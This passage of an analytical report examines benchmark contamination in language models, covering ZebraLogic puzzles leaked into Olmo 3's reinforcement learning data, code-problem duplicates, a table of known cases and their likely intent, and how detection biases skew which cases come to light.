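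Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the 14.3% rate holds for the whole benchmark, and hidden rules made the difference between failure and success on slightly more than half of the affected tasks, K3.1 Pro would have no lead over GPT-6 Astra without them. This estimate is in the upper range for the effect, because the model might have solved many of those tasks anyway.

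### Olmo 3's data, stage by stage

Searching the training data avoids most of these problems, since a match shows directly where a question was. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data, including all of the data for the three stages that produced the Instruct version: fine-tuning on about 2 million examples, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 260,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on 169,000 prompts.

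The exact copies were of puzzles from ZebraLogic. The reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the benchmark's 1,000 logic puzzles, and at least 70% of the larger ones. The true share could be higher because the researchers checked only the ten closest training examples for each puzzle. The Olmo team have since corrected the dataset.

Because the Olmo team published ZebraLogic scores after each stage, it is possible to see roughly what the leak was worth:

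| After this stage | ZebraLogic score | Test puzzles found in that stage's data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 18.0% | Few or none reported |
| DPO | 28.4% | None |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.9% | At least 49.5% |

The model gained 10.4 points in the stage where the search found no test puzzles and another 4.5 points later. Spiesberger's group attribute the first gain to a general improvement in logical reasoning and think the second was probably due to the leak. If the whole 4.5 points came from the leaked puzzles, the model improved by about 9 points on those puzzles. Reinforcement learning on other material may have produced part of the second gain, so the leak's effect could be smaller.

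The researchers think the contamination was probably accidental, and the circumstances support this. The Olmo team published the dataset containing the leaked test set, which a team trying to hide the leak would be unlikely to do. The team also had a procedure for removing test questions, but it probably never compared this dataset with ZebraLogic, since exact copies are the easiest kind to find. If each leaked puzzle appeared once, the copies made up only 0.3% of the prompts.

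The researchers found semantic duplicates of both MBPP and CodeForces problems in every dataset. The CodeForces duplicates were most common in the pretraining, fine-tuning and DPO data. These results can't be used to rank the stages by contamination, because the researchers examined at most 100 candidate matches per problem in each dataset and searched only 1% of the earlier data.

The CodeForces results also depend on how many matches the researchers checked for each problem. The closest match was a semantic duplicate for 28% of problems, but 76% had at least one duplicate when the researchers considered 100 matches. If the language model that judged the matches had wrongly accepted 0.5% of unrelated pairs, 39% of problems would have had at least one false duplicate among their 100 matches. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many such errors. The MBPP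 result is more reliable because the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of its problems.

Filtering would have missed most of these duplicates. Together, the methods that Spiesberger's group tried removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

The closest comparison is NVIDIA's audit of its own post-training data, which found matches for 6.0% of test questions. That is far below the ZebraLogic figure, but it is an average across many benchmarks, and one overlooked test set can be badly contaminated even when the average is low. The two audits show that accidental contamination in post-training is common enough for developers or outsiders to find when they can read the data.

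### Intent in the known cases

The stage at which contamination entered is known with certainty only where someone could inspect the data or the developer explained what happened. In the other cases, the evidence indicates only whether it entered before or after the base model was finished.

| Case | Where the test data most likely entered | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, several benchmarks | Pretraining, by the developers' account | Accidental |
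| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, at least four benchmarks | Pretraining or mid-training | Undetermined |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base, mainly HumanEval | Pretraining or mid-training | Undetermined, but could easily be accidental |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base, under a tenth of HumanEval | Pretraining or mid-training | Probably accidental |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Probably post-training | Undetermined, and the leak itself is less certain |
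| Olmo 3 Instruct, ZebraLogic | Reinforcement learning | Probably accidental |
| NVIDIA's 2026 models, 30 benchmarks | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, mostly removed before training | Accidental |

None of these cases is confirmed as deliberate cheating at any stage, but that is only weak evidence that cheating is rare. The accidental cases are well documented because the developers published their data or reported the problem themselves, and a developer who added a test set on purpose would be unlikely to do either.

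### Why the known cases can mislead

Several of the known cases come from base models, but which cases are known depends on how often auditors catch contamination as well as how often it happens. These cases are therefore only tentative evidence that most contamination enters before fine-tuning.

Most known cases of contamination could come from pretraining even if contamination were equally common at both stages. Suppose 100 models were contaminated in pretraining and another 100 in fine-tuning. Auditors catch 30 of the first group, because base models recite whole questions, and 10 of the second, because many of those models memorised only answers. Three quarters of the known cases would then come from pretraining.

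In general, if $n_P$ models were contaminated in pretraining and $n_F$ in fine-tuning, and auditors catch shares $d_P$ and $d_F$ of them, the share of known cases that comes from pretraining is

$$\frac{n_P d_P}{n_P d_P + n_F d_F}$$

If tests caught contamination from pretraining three times as often as contamination from fine-tuning, pretraining would account for 60% of known cases even if it had contaminated 100 models and fine-tuning 200. The threefold difference is hypothetical, and the real one could be larger for the continuation test. That test depends on the model having learned the wording and order of the questions, and a model learns neither from masked, shuffled fine-tuning data.

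Searches of training data can have the opposite bias. Spiesberger's group searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining data. If a puzzle had four copies scattered through the pretraining data, their sample had about a 4% chance of including one, while even a single copy in the reinforcement learning data was certain to be searched. Finding ZebraLogic in the reinforcement learning data is therefore no evidence that the pretraining data was cleaner.

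To correct for both biases, researchers would need to know the catch rate at each stage. They could estimate it by planting test questions at each stage in otherwise similar models, masking the questions in some fine-tuning runs, and having auditors look for the leaks without knowing where they were. If the planted leaks resembled real ones, dividing the number of known cases at each stage by its catch rate would give a rough estimate of the total number of cases at that stage.
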